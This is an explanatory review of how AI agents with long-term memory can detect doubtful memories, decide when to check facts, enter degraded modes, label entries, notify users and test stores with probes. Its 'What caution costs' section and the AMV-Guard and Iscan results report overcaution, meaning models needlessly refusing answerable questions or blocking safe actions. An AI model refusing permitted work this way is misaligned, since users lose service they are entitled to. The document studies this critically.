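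Models therefore tend to notice missing evidence more easily than wrong evidence in its place, at least when the whole answer is missing and they have instructions to look for gaps. Setiawan, Mohammadi and Spencer didn't test frontier models, so their rates may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. Stronger models should do better when the text contains a clue, such as two limits with different dates, and they may know that a planted public fact is false. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the leading models in early 2026, missed most of the false premises in the STALE benchmark even though the contrary evidence was in its context.

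More capability can't help when there is no clue, for example when the store contains only the January limit. Any warning then has to come from the entry's age or from a check with the manager or the accounts system.

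## How a system can narrow what it does when confidence falls

An estimate of retrieval confidence is useful only if a low estimate changes what the agent does next. The agent can refuse to act, but it also has several milder options. The right choice depends on why the memory is doubtful and how the agent was going to use it.

### Seven responses to a doubtful memory

The table lists the responses roughly in order of how much service the user loses.

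| Response | Kind of decline it suits | What the purchasing assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Use the memory | None that matters for this action | Drafts an order using the recorded limit |
| Search again | Crowding, where the entry exists but others outrank it | Searches only the finance entries |
| Check the source | Damage from rewriting, or a change that another system records | Rereads the June message or looks in the accounts system |
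| Proceed without the memory | Lessons and past fixes that may not apply here | Ignores an old workaround for a supplier's website |
| Ask the user | Stale facts, conflicts and details missing from every record | Asks the manager whether 25,000 euros is still the limit |
| Limit itself to drafts or read-only actions | Doubt about the whole store, for example after a change of embedding model | Prepares orders for the manager to place |
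| Stop | Suspected tampering, or an irreversible action that nobody can confirm | Suspends purchasing |

An agent should choose from this list according to where the information it needs is likely to be, rather than try each option in order. If the store holds only the January limit, every new search will return the same obsolete figure, so the assistant should go straight to the accounts system or the manager. If the archive still has the June message, asking the manager about rent wastes her time.

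An agent can safely ignore a doubtful memory only when the memory is optional help, such as a workaround for the supplier's website. Without the workaround, the agent can still try the website in the ordinary way. But if the memory is a restriction, such as a budget limit, ignoring it leaves the agent free to spend any amount. So when the agent doubts a restriction, it has to hold back the actions that the restriction covers.

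### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a memory is wrong, L the loss if the agent acts on a wrong memory, and c the cost of checking it. Acting without a check has an expected cost of p × L. If the check always reveals an error in time to avoid the loss, checking first costs c whatever the result. The agent should therefore check when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

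Suppose the limit recorded in memory has an 8% chance of being wrong and a check costs 5. If a wrong payment would cost 500, paying without a check has an expected loss of 40, so the check is worthwhile. If a wrong draft would cost 20, the expected loss is 1.60, so the system can write the draft without checking. The check is worthwhile for the payment when the chance of error is above 1%, but for the draft only when it is above 25%. With a single confidence threshold for every action, the system would either check too many drafts or make too many payments unchecked.

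The rule applies to one action at a time, but one check can protect several. Four drafts that depend on the same limit have a combined expected loss of 6.40, which is enough to justify a check even though no single draft would be.

Real checks can be wrong too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, work out the best decision when a check has a known error rate and declining also has a cost. Suppose the check gives the right verdict 90% of the time and declining the action costs 50. The check then confirms the memory in 83.6% of cases, after which the chance of error is about 1%. In the other 16.4% it contradicts the memory, and the chance of error rises to about 44%. The three options have these expected costs:

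| Decision | Expected cost | Cheapest when the possible loss is |
|---|---|---|
| Act without checking | 0.08 × L | below about 183 |
| Check, and act only if the check confirms the memory | 5 + 0.164 × 50 + 0.008 × L | between about 183 and 4,600 |
| Decline without checking | 50 | above 4,600 |

The 0.008 is the chance that the memory is wrong and the check confirms it anyway. If the possible loss is 10,000, acting on even a confirmed memory has an expected loss of about 96, which is more than the loss from declining. No result could then justify acting, so the check would be wasted. With a perfect check, the agent in this example would never need to decline before checking, however large the possible loss.

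A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. An agent that would place the order whatever the manager replied gains nothing by asking her, because the chance of error, averaged over her two possible replies, is still 8%.

### Checking the facts behind an action

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that sits between an agent's planner and its tools. It handles each proposed action in five steps:

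1. It lets read-only actions pass and stops any action that would change something or affect the outside world.
2. A language model and a set of fixed rules list the facts on which the action depends. For a text message, these include the contact's number and whether the phone has a mobile connection.
3. A statistical model estimates the probability that each remembered fact is wrong, using signs such as its age, its source and its consistency with other entries.
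4. The program estimates the expected loss and looks for a check that could improve the decision by more than the check costs. It runs the most valuable one and recalculates after each result.
5. It allows the action, declines it, or sends it back to the planner if a necessary fact has turned out to be false.

When an action depends on two doubtful facts, checking just one may not seem worthwhile, because the action could still be too risky even if that fact were confirmed. AMV-Guard therefore also evaluates pairs of checks. In one configuration, it allowed all safe actions with this step and only 17% without it.

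The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulation of tools such as contacts, messaging and network settings. Wang and colleagues let an agent store facts, changed some of the facts without telling it, and recorded the next action it proposed. They ran 600 such cases, each with three random seeds. The static version in the table had the same information as AMV-Guard.

| Method | Cases with a harmful action | Safe actions allowed | Average cost of checks | Task success |
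|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 100% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| Static version | 0% | 100% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 100% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard cut the cost of checks by a third compared with the static version. Checking everything still allowed many harmful actions, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks gave wrong results. The zeros are partly due to the setting, since Wang and colleagues fitted the program to other cases from the same simulator. About 7% of AMV-Guard's runs also did some harm when planning mistakes outside its control are included. Task success is a poor guide to safety here. The agent that never checked succeeded in 68.2% of runs and did harm in 68.8%, so at least 37% of its runs did both.

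To isolate the effect of the stakes, Wang and colleagues changed only the loss and kept the memory and action the same. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It carried out no harmful high-loss actions, while a version that ignored the loss carried them out in 64.2% of cases.

The results were weaker in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, where Wang and colleagues transferred only the decision rule. Harmful actions fell from 36 of 190 cases without checks to 15 with AMV-Guard, but the static version did almost as well, with 16. AMV-Guard also blocked about 30% of safe actions, and task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

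Any method of this kind requires somebody to put a figure on the loss, and the program can check only the facts that it has listed. When the tools belonged to a subject area that wasn't in the program's training, the share of cases with harmful actions rose to 15.2%. AMV-Guard would stop the order for twelve desks only if it had listed the budget as a fact that the order depends on.

### From grading documents to grading actions

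The practice of grading a search and branching on the grade goes back to Corrective RAG. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a small language model to score each retrieved document for relevance. Two thresholds turn the scores into three grades:

- **Correct:** at least one document scores above the upper threshold. The system splits the documents into short passages and keeps the relevant ones.
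- **Incorrect:** every document scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. The system combines the relevant passages with a web search.

Yan and colleagues added the middle grade because, in early experiments with only two grades, the results depended heavily on the grader's accuracy. One wrong grade could switch the system entirely to the wrong source.

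Yalavarthi (2026) later rebuilt the system with the same grader in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* and tested it on 1,385 questions about obscure subjects. The rebuilt system answered 54.4% correctly, and plain retrieval answered 51.4%. Its accuracy was 78.1% on questions graded Correct, 19.3% on those graded Ambiguous and 36.1% on those graded Incorrect. The 78.1% mostly reflects which questions were graded Correct, since the overall gain over plain retrieval was only three points.

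The main run didn't include a web search. When Yalavarthi added a Wikipedia search, accuracy on the Ambiguous questions rose to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. These are single runs, so a difference of a point or so could be due to chance.

An analysis of nine examples suggested that the grader also judged relevance narrowly, mainly by matching names in the question with names in the document. It most often graded questions about a person's religion as Correct, but the system answered only 5% of those 40 questions correctly. It graded 88.3% of questions in a science test as Ambiguous. Such a grader would approve the January budget limit, as would the sufficiency judges described earlier.

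Later systems keep the branches but grade different things. The controller by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, grades how much the retrieved memories agree, and AMV-Guard grades the risk of a particular action.

### Leaving a memory out

An agent can decline to use a memory and still attempt the task. This suits coding agents that store past fixes, because they can usually work from the current error message instead. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes two database faults that produced nearly identical logs. One required closing a leftover connection, and the other required rerunning an upgrade command. An agent that matched the log to the wrong stored fix could make things worse. Users can see when an agent refuses to answer, but they may never learn that a bad memory led it to the wrong fix.

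Iscan's controller is a contextual bandit, a method that picks one action from a fixed list based on a description of the situation, then learns from the reward. It doesn't plan several steps ahead. The description has 16 features, including the gap between the two best scores, whether the commands and file paths match, and how often similar memories have misled the agent. Four of the seven actions supply memory: the best fix, a summary of the top three, a narrow search or a broad search. The other three are to continue without memory, to abstain explicitly and to ask for feedback.

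The reward for each decision is

r = 2V + A + 0.5C − 4F − R − (small costs for time and text)

Each letter is 1 if its event happened and 0 otherwise. V means tests verified the fix, A means the user accepted it, and C means abstaining was correct. F means the controller supplied a wrong memory, and R means the user rejected it.

Suppose a good fix earns both V and A, a wrong one incurs only the penalty of 4, and abstaining is correct whenever the fix would have been wrong. If p is the chance that the fix is wrong, using it has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 3(1 − p) − 4p > 0.5p, or when p is below 40%. These weights alone are fairly permissive, but the controller is stricter in practice because it also subtracts a penalty for risk and applies safety rules that can override its choice.

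One test used 32 cases designed to look like stored faults while needing a different fix. Ordinary retrieval always supplied a memory, and by Iscan's labels, 75% of the cases were false positives. The controller supplied no wrong memories. Neither did a fixed threshold that could abstain, so this test supports abstention but not the more complicated learning method. In a replay of 80 past decisions, the controller succeeded in 62.5% and a simpler risk-sensitive bandit in 60%, a difference of two decisions. Without the options that withhold memory, the controller supplied a wrong memory in 17.5% of decisions.

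The controller was often too cautious. In a separate set of 56 cases, it withheld memory every time, which was right in 32 and wrong in 24. None of the tests used a live language model, so they measure the controller's choices but not whether a coding agent fixes more faults with it.

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Meta, addresses a different failure, in which an agent stops acting on information it has already seen during a long task. A second language model, the memory agent, reads the last eight messages at each step, updates a store of facts and past attempts, and decides whether to write the working agent a short reminder or stay silent. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the booking system listed them as an ordinary member. An agent running without reminders paid compensation, while one running with the memory agent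 was reminded to rely on the verified record.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.9% of command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 37.6%. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the gain was only two tasks out of 85. Wu and colleagues studied the design more closely on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench.

| What Sonnet 4.5 receives | Tasks solved |
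|---|---|
| No extra help | 55.0% |
| A reminder when the memory agent chooses to give one | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| The whole memory store at every step | 58.6% |
| Advice from Opus 4.6 without a memory store | 60.8% |
| Search results from Mem0 | 60.8% |

Reminders clearly helped, but the option to stay silent made almost no difference overall. With that option, the system solved 39 of 50 airline tasks instead of 36, but it did slightly worse in the other two areas. Wu and colleagues emphasise an average that weights each area equally, on which the option adds 0.8 points. The result for advice without a memory store suggests that much of the gain from reminders came from having a stronger model review the work.

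Withholding memories probably mattered much more in Iscan's tests than in Wu and colleagues' because the memories were different. Iscan used old fixes chosen because they looked misleadingly similar to the current fault, while Wu and colleagues used information from the task in progress, which is usually relevant. The case for withholding memories is therefore strongest when they come from earlier tasks.

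### Degraded modes with separate entry and exit conditions

A check before each action deals with doubt about particular entries. If the whole store is in doubt, the confidence estimates may also be wrong, and it is safer to switch the agent to a degraded mode that limits what it may do. To decide when to switch, the system can periodically test its memory with questions whose answers are known, called test probes. The thresholds below are illustrative, and an office where errors would do more harm would set them higher.

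| Mode | What the assistant may do | Enters when | Leaves when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Places orders within the limit | The system starts with a tested memory | A narrower mode applies |
| Confirm first | Places an order after the manager confirms the limit | Probe accuracy falls below 80% | Accuracy reaches 90% |
| Drafts only | Prepares orders for the manager to place | Accuracy falls below 60%, or someone changes the embedding model | Accuracy reaches 75% on new questions |
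| Stopped | Nothing | Someone suspects tampering | A person has inspected the store |

The thresholds for entering and leaving the narrower mode should differ, as they do in a thermostat, because measured accuracy varies by chance. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 90% and the system asks it 50 new questions a day. Its measured accuracy will fall below 90% on about 38% of days. With a single threshold at 90%, the mode would change about every second day, and the manager wouldn't know what to expect. If the assistant enters the narrower mode below 80% and leaves it at 90%, a false alarm occurs about once in 107 days.

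The lower entry threshold makes the system slower to notice a small decline. If true accuracy drops to 70%, the first day's questions trigger the switch to the narrower mode 92% of the time, but if it drops only to 85%, the switch takes about eight days on average. Asking more questions shortens that delay only if the entry threshold also rises. With 200 questions a day and a threshold of 85%, the switch takes about two days on average, and false alarms are about as rare as before. With 50 questions a day, an operator who fears wrong payments more than interruptions could have the system enter the narrower mode below 90% and leave it at 96%, but a memory that is truly 90% accurate would then spend about three-quarters of its time in that mode.

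The system also needs evidence that its memory has recovered before it leaves drafts-only mode. A week without failed orders doesn't show this, because the assistant placed no orders in that time. The system has to keep running the test probes, preferably with questions about the kind of fact that failed.

### Guidance for outages and guidance for wrong content

Amazon Web Services' guidance *Agent memory and state management* describes three modes for agents with degraded memory: full, session-only and stateless. In session-only mode, the agent has the current conversation but not its long-term memory, and in stateless mode it has neither. The system switches between modes automatically, including back to full mode, based on measures of the memory's health, and it tells users when its capability is reduced.

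AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP02 Architect fault-tolerant memory stores with redundancy and failover* recommends triggers and fallbacks that suit a memory store that has stopped responding. When a store returns too many errors, the agent stops waiting for it and switches to a cached copy of frequently used items. Operators rehearse such failures and compare the results with a written description of the expected behavior. They could easily extend these rehearsals to bad content by planting an outdated spending limit in a test store and checking whether the assistant still spends money.

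A store that returns the January limit produces no errors, so an error-rate trigger wouldn't fire. The fallback can also cause the problem, because a cache saved in May would supply the old limit during an outage in July. In session-only mode, the assistant can't see the budget limit but still has permission to place orders, so the designer has to withdraw that permission separately.

Some AWS guidance does address content failures. The memory guidance lists retrieval quality among the things to monitor and warns about stale material in undivided stores, while the security guidance describes quarantining affected entries across agents. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* also warns that fixed alarm thresholds can fire too often or miss a gradual decline, and it suggests combining several signals. But returning to full mode automatically is much safer after an outage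 than after a content failure, because a store with wrong content keeps responding throughout, so a response doesn't show that the content has been fixed.

### What caution costs

The most visible drawback is needless refusal. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions about invented companies and products, with instructions to say so when the documents didn't support an answer. In the English version, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 58 of the 60 unanswerable questions correctly, and GPT-5 handled 56. But Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 20 of the 54 answerable questions, while GPT-5 refused five. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both counts, so a tendency to refuse doesn't prove good judgement. The test is small and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the gap in needless refusals between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 is too large to dismiss.

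Needless refusals matter more in daily use than in a test where half the questions have no answer. Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests are answerable. At these rates, Claude Sonnet 4 would needlessly refuse about 352 of them and GPT-5 about 88, while Claude Sonnet 4 would correctly refuse only one or two more of the 50 unanswerable requests. An operator who measures only wrong answers would prefer Claude Sonnet 4, even though it is the worse assistant for these requests.

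The next drawback is delay. Iscan's controller makes its choice in less than a millisecond, so deciding whether to trust a memory can add almost no delay. Wu and colleagues' memory agent needs an extra call to a large model at each step. Replacing that model with a smaller, untrained one, Qwen3.5-27B, made the working agent perform slightly worse than it did with no memory agent, although training reversed this. The manager may take hours to answer a question. The assistant can reduce that delay by preparing the order while it waits, and by asking one question that covers several orders.

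The most dangerous problem is false reassurance from a check that reads the same faulty store. An assistant that searches its own notes to verify the misread limit of 52,000 euros may find a plan based on the same mistake. An independent check with 90% reliability would reduce an 8% chance of error to about 1%, but a check that reads a copy of the same entry leaves the chance at 8%. A system that treats this second check as independent would approve payments with about eight times the risk it had calculated.

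AMV-Guard doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on a stated reliability for each check. For a payment, the assistant should therefore check the original message or the accounts system, or ask the manager. The manager's answer is independent only if the assistant asks her what the limit is. If it asks her to approve 52,000 euros, she may agree without noticing the figure.

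## How to report memory quality to users and operators

A system that has found a doubtful memory can report it to the reader model, the user and the operator. The reader model needs a label on each retrieved item to determine how to use that item. The user needs a notice about the doubtful memory that affects the current request. The operator needs figures for the whole store that show whether its quality is falling, and at which stage.

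### Labels for the reader model

Each label in the table gives the reader something that the text of an entry often lacks. The examples are invented.

| Label | Example for the budget limit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Message of 3 June, last confirmed on 20 August | It gives the entry's age, but not how often such facts change |
| Source | Office manager: "The limit is now 25,000 euros, not counting rent" | A reliable person's statement can still be out of date |
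| Owner | Main office | Another office's limit looks the same without it |
| Status | Current, replaced 40,000 euros in June | "Current" means only that the system knows of no later value |
| Pending updates | Two messages not yet processed | The messages may have nothing to do with the budget |

Vectorize's *Staleness-Aware Memory* describes a flag for pending updates in Hindsight, the company's memory system. Hindsight stores raw facts immediately and later consolidates them into derived entries called observations. When an agent reads an observation, Hindsight adds a flag based on how many new memories await consolidation. The flag is "up to date" for none, "slightly stale" for one to nine and "stale" for ten or more. The agent's instructions are to check important stale observations against the raw facts before answering.

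Vectorize gives no test results, so this is an example of a design, not evidence that it works. The flag also measures only how far behind the system is in processing messages. It would mark the budget limit as stale if ten messages about desk colours were waiting, but only slightly stale if the one waiting message was about a cut to the limit. If the manager announced the cut in a meeting and nobody told the assistant, the flag would still be "up to date".

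### Whether models heed the labels

Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, found that the same kind of label can work in one task and fail in another. In one test, models still used 59 or 60 of 60 facts labelled with an end date that had already passed. In another, the prompt gave today's date and the date the note was written, and allowed the answer "UNKNOWN". Each of three models gave that answer for nearly all the expired facts. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. But a model probably needs today's date to recognise that a fact has expired, and it probably also needs an acceptable alternative to using that fact.

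Displaying an empty field can be worse than leaving it out. When Panthi and colleagues displayed an empty end-date field from Graphiti, the graph memory described earlier, as "valid until: not set", all three models became more confident that temporary-sounding facts still held, even though the field was empty only because nobody had supplied an end date.

Panthi and colleagues also tested whether a note's wording affects what a model does. Each model received a dated note and a request, and could either act on the note or ask the user to confirm it first. Half the notes used forms like "works at Corvida", and the other half used forms like "is working at Corvida", which suggests a more temporary situation.

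| Model | Age of the note | Acted without asking, "works" | Acted without asking, "is working" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 months | 58% | 66% |

The difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could be due to chance, and Kimi K2.6 responded in the opposite direction from the others. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, while Gemma 4 31B never asked. Operators should therefore test labels with the model that will read them, and again whenever they change models. The experiment used synthetic notes and counted how often models asked, but didn't measure how often asking prevented a mistake.

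Models that write memories often remove clues that a statement is temporary. When DeepSeek V4 Flash stored 120 temporary-sounding statements as free text, it rewrote 99 of them as standing facts. GLM-5.2 then treated notes from temporary-sounding and lasting statements almost alike, but distinguished them again when each record also kept the user's own words. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) likewise reports that giving the reading model the original sentence restored accuracy that was lost when it had only a terse extracted fact. The paper also gives indirect evidence that models use labels, since removing markers such as "[OUTDATED]" from a benchmark lowered accuracy by up to 14 points.

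If the system knows that a value has been replaced, removing the old value from the prompt is safer than labeling it, unless the question is about the past. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, the single-value store described earlier avoided replaced values, while a store that didn't match updates to facts put a replaced value into 70.3% of prompts, usually beside the current one. The benchmark revised far more facts than most real stores would. The single-value store's remaining errors came from people with the same name, which is a reason to also label each value with its owner.

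Instructions are a weaker safeguard. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) notes that a model told to favour recent statements can still choose the wrong one. In Spencer's test, described earlier, the label "unconfirmed" didn't stop a model from asserting a claim. For a payment, a program should hold the order when the limit is uncertain, regardless of how the reader interprets the label.

### What to tell the user

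A useful notice covers the fact in doubt, the reason for the doubt, what the system has done about it and what the user can do. The reason matters because a missing record, an old record and a conflict call for different replies.

| Situation | Notice from the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|
| No record | "I found no budget limit for this year in the finance entries or your messages. There may still be one. I've prepared the desk order but haven't placed it. What is the limit?" |
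| Possibly out of date | "The last limit I have is 40,000 euros, from your message of 12 January, and I've found no confirmation since. I've prepared the order for twelve desks (31,200 euros) but haven't placed it. What is the limit now?" |
| Records disagree | "You gave the limit as 25,000 euros on 3 June, and the finance director gave it as 30,000 an hour later. Ten desks would cost 26,000, so I haven't placed the order. Which limit applies?" |

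The first notice includes "There may still be one" so that the user doesn't take a failed search to mean that no limit exists. In all three notices, the assistant asks for the limit itself rather than for approval of a recorded figure. The third notice is necessary only because 26,000 euros lies between the two limits. The assistant could decline an order for 31,200 euros without finding out which limit is correct, because the order would exceed both.

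These notices would be much less useful:

- "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." This could appear under every reply, and it doesn't mention the limit.
- "Memory confidence: 67%." The manager can't tell whether the doubt concerns the limit, the price or the supplier.
- "There is no budget limit on record, so I've placed the order." The assistant has treated missing information as permission.
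- "I can't complete this request." The manager doesn't know that a one-line reply would solve the problem.

Software should decide when to send a notice, because models rarely ask for clarification on their own. In a puzzle task from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1 asked about 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 about 6.2% and GPT-5 about 16.7%, though all three often chose the wrong piece.

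### How people respond to expressed uncertainty

Poelitz and colleagues also tested which messages help people catch a model's mistakes. They showed 210 participants recordings in which a person tells a model which puzzle piece to place. Participants then chose whether to accept the model's move or intervene. They could see the board only in the condition in the last row of the table.

| What participants received | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
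|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with a hedge when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The description expressed no doubt, but it helped people catch mistakes because they could compare it with the instruction. A purchasing assistant can allow the same comparison by stating which record it used, for example "I applied the limit of 40,000 euros from your message of 12 January".

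The hedges in the third row worked so well because the experimenters knew which moves were wrong. A real system has to rely on its own estimate, as in the fourth row. On these moves, the model's uncertainty identified mistakes no better than chance. People accepted somewhat fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but they also rejected many more correct ones. Since only 36% of the moves were correct, people made about 46 mistaken decisions per 100 moves with these hedges and 44 without them. The decisions had no consequences, so people might behave differently with real orders.

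*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered medical questions with help from a model that was right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often (73% of the time, compared with 67%). Scores for each step made people check less, and they searched the web on about 25% of questions instead of 34%. The model's confidence scores may have been poor, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from better ones.

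Giving a reason may not make people more careful either. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the system. Showing sources may work better. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A notice about the limit should therefore include the relevant sentence from the manager's message, so she can check it at a glance.

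None of these experiments tested notices about an agent's memory. The case for including the four parts rests mainly on what the user needs in order to reply.

### When there are too many warnings

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested frequent warnings in ordinary use by giving 45 chatbot users a browser extension that flags possible problems such as invented facts and overconfidence. For the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them to users. In the second week it displayed warnings, flagging 44% of responses. Users found about a third of the warnings they rated unhelpful.

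Almost all users said the tool made them more aware of possible harms, but the conversation logs showed no clear change in behaviour. In surveys, users reported all five checking habits, such as comparing answers from different models, less often for the second week than before. The surveys covered different periods, so the warnings may not have caused the drop. Some users also felt more comfortable trusting responses without a flag. A purchasing assistant that warns about some memories could likewise make the others seem verified, including those with errors it can't detect.

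When mistakes are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 orders rely on a wrong memory. A detector that catches four of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95 orders will send 13 or 14 notices, only four of them justified. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% reduces the total to about six, with the same four justified.

*Project Hermes* (2026) cites a 2009 source reporting that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-interaction and similar alerts. Clinicians may have been right to override many of them, so the figure doesn't prove that they had stopped reading the alerts. Elangovan and colleagues didn't measure whether their users paid less attention over time, and two weeks is a short time to test that.

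With general disclaimers, a system doesn't have to choose when to warn, but the evidence for them is mixed. *PaperTrail* cites an experiment in which simple, persistent disclaimers could be effective. In an exploratory survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect from where a disclaimer was placed, and some respondents took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

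### Why ratings and uptime miss silent errors

Operators often monitor user ratings and how reliably the service responds, but neither measure detects a wrong answer that looks right. For example, the manager may give the desk order five stars in September and discover in November that it went over budget.

Experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) show that people can be confident in answers that are mostly wrong. When accuracy was not rewarded, people who could consult an AI whose advice was mostly wrong answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Yet their average confidence was 75.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.6. They would probably have rated the advice highly.

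Averaging user ratings hides even the errors that users notice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, but users notice only ten of them and give those one star. If the other 990 answers average 4.5 stars, the overall average is still 4.47.

Uptime doesn't reveal wrong content in a memory store, because the store keeps responding. AWS recommends monitoring each stage of an agent's processing, because total response times and error rates don't show which stage caused a problem. This helps operators locate slow or failed searches, but they still need test queries with known answers to find searches that return wrong results.

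### Test probes

Test probes supply those known answers. The operator can plant invented facts in a test copy of the store, or select real facts and confirm the answers in a source outside the store. *MemArena* (2026) selects facts that are old, involve several people, or came up in more than one session. *MemTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, uses five kinds of question that are also suitable for an office.

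| Kind of probe | Example | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | "What is the budget limit?" | 25,000 euros |
| Past value | "What was the limit in March?" | 40,000 euros |
| Change over time | "How has the limit changed this year?" | It fell from 40,000 to 25,000 in June |
| Fact never mentioned | "What is our travel budget?" | No record |
| False premise | "Since we have 40,000 to spend, which desks should we buy?" | A correction of the limit |

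The last two kinds show whether the agent admits a gap in its memory and objects to a mistake. *MemTrace* also asks questions before and after an update, which can distinguish a fact the memory never held from a change it missed.

A model can pass a probe without using its memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested six models on claims that depended on a supplied text, and found that the models gave the same value without the text in 10% to 60% of cases. Invented facts with unusual values make lucky guesses less likely. Yuan and colleagues ask each question with and without the memory, and record whether the memory improved, worsened or did not change the answer.

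The agent should answer from a read-only copy of the store, so that the probe questions don't become memories. For each fact, the operator separately records whether the store holds it, whether the search returned it and whether the answer used it correctly. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with digital models of buildings, uses a language model to judge the last two. For a fact such as a budget limit, a program can look for the figure in the store, the search log and the answer.

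Here are two invented monthly results for the same 200 facts:

| Stage reached | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 198 | 198 |
| Stored and retrieved | 194 | 184 |
| Stored, retrieved and used correctly | 190 | 180 |

The pass rate fell from 95% to 90%. The number of facts lost between storage and retrieval rose from 4 to 14, while the other losses stayed the same. The operator should therefore look for crowding or a fault in the index before changing the model.

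Probes should include tasks as well as questions, because Zhu and colleagues found with AgingBench that accuracy falls when a request depends on a fact without naming it. For example, if the assistant's memory should contain an order limit below twelve desks, the operator could ask it to order twelve in a test environment where the ordering tool doesn't contact the supplier. The assistant passes if it declines the order or asks about the limit. If it can state the limit when asked directly but fails the task, the limit is in the memory store and the assistant either didn't look for it or ignored it.

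### How many probes are enough

The standard error gives the typical size of the chance variation in a measured pass rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a measured pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of probes. At a pass rate of 95%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 200 probes and 3.1 with 50. A fall to 90% is more than three standard errors with 200 probes, but only 1.6 with 50.

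Suppose an alarm sounds when the result is more than two standard errors below 95%.

| Probes per round | Alarm sounds at | False alarms if the true rate is still 95% | Chance of detecting a fall to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 passes or fewer | 4% | 38% |
| 200 | 183 passes or fewer | 2% | 79% |

These figures assume the operator knows the normal pass rate accurately. If the 95% came from a single earlier round of 200 different probes, both results would contain chance error, and a five-point fall would be less than two standard errors. Several early rounds give a better baseline. Repeating the same probes also helps, because the operator can count how many changed from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. Including a few new probes in each round guards against improving the system only on the repeated ones.

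The calculation also assumes that probes fail independently. Forty probes about one supplier may all fail together, so they provide much less information than forty about different subjects. Small groups also give uncertain results. If only 20 of the 200 probes concern spending limits, a 95% pass rate on them has a standard error of 4.9 points, so facts that can cause expensive mistakes need a larger share of the probes.

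The operator's report should give the number of probes beside each pass rate and separate the results by stage, kind of fact, and question or task. It should also include the backlog of unprocessed memories and any recent change of model, because either can explain a sudden fall in pass rates. A clear fall can trigger one of the degraded modes described earlier.

The report should also include how many notices the assistant sent to users and how many led to a correction. If the manager confirms the recorded limit 49 times out of 50, the assistant is probably asking too often, or the manager may be agreeing without reading. Her replies cover only memories that the assistant already doubted, so the operator should also check a random sample of the memories that the assistant used without a notice.
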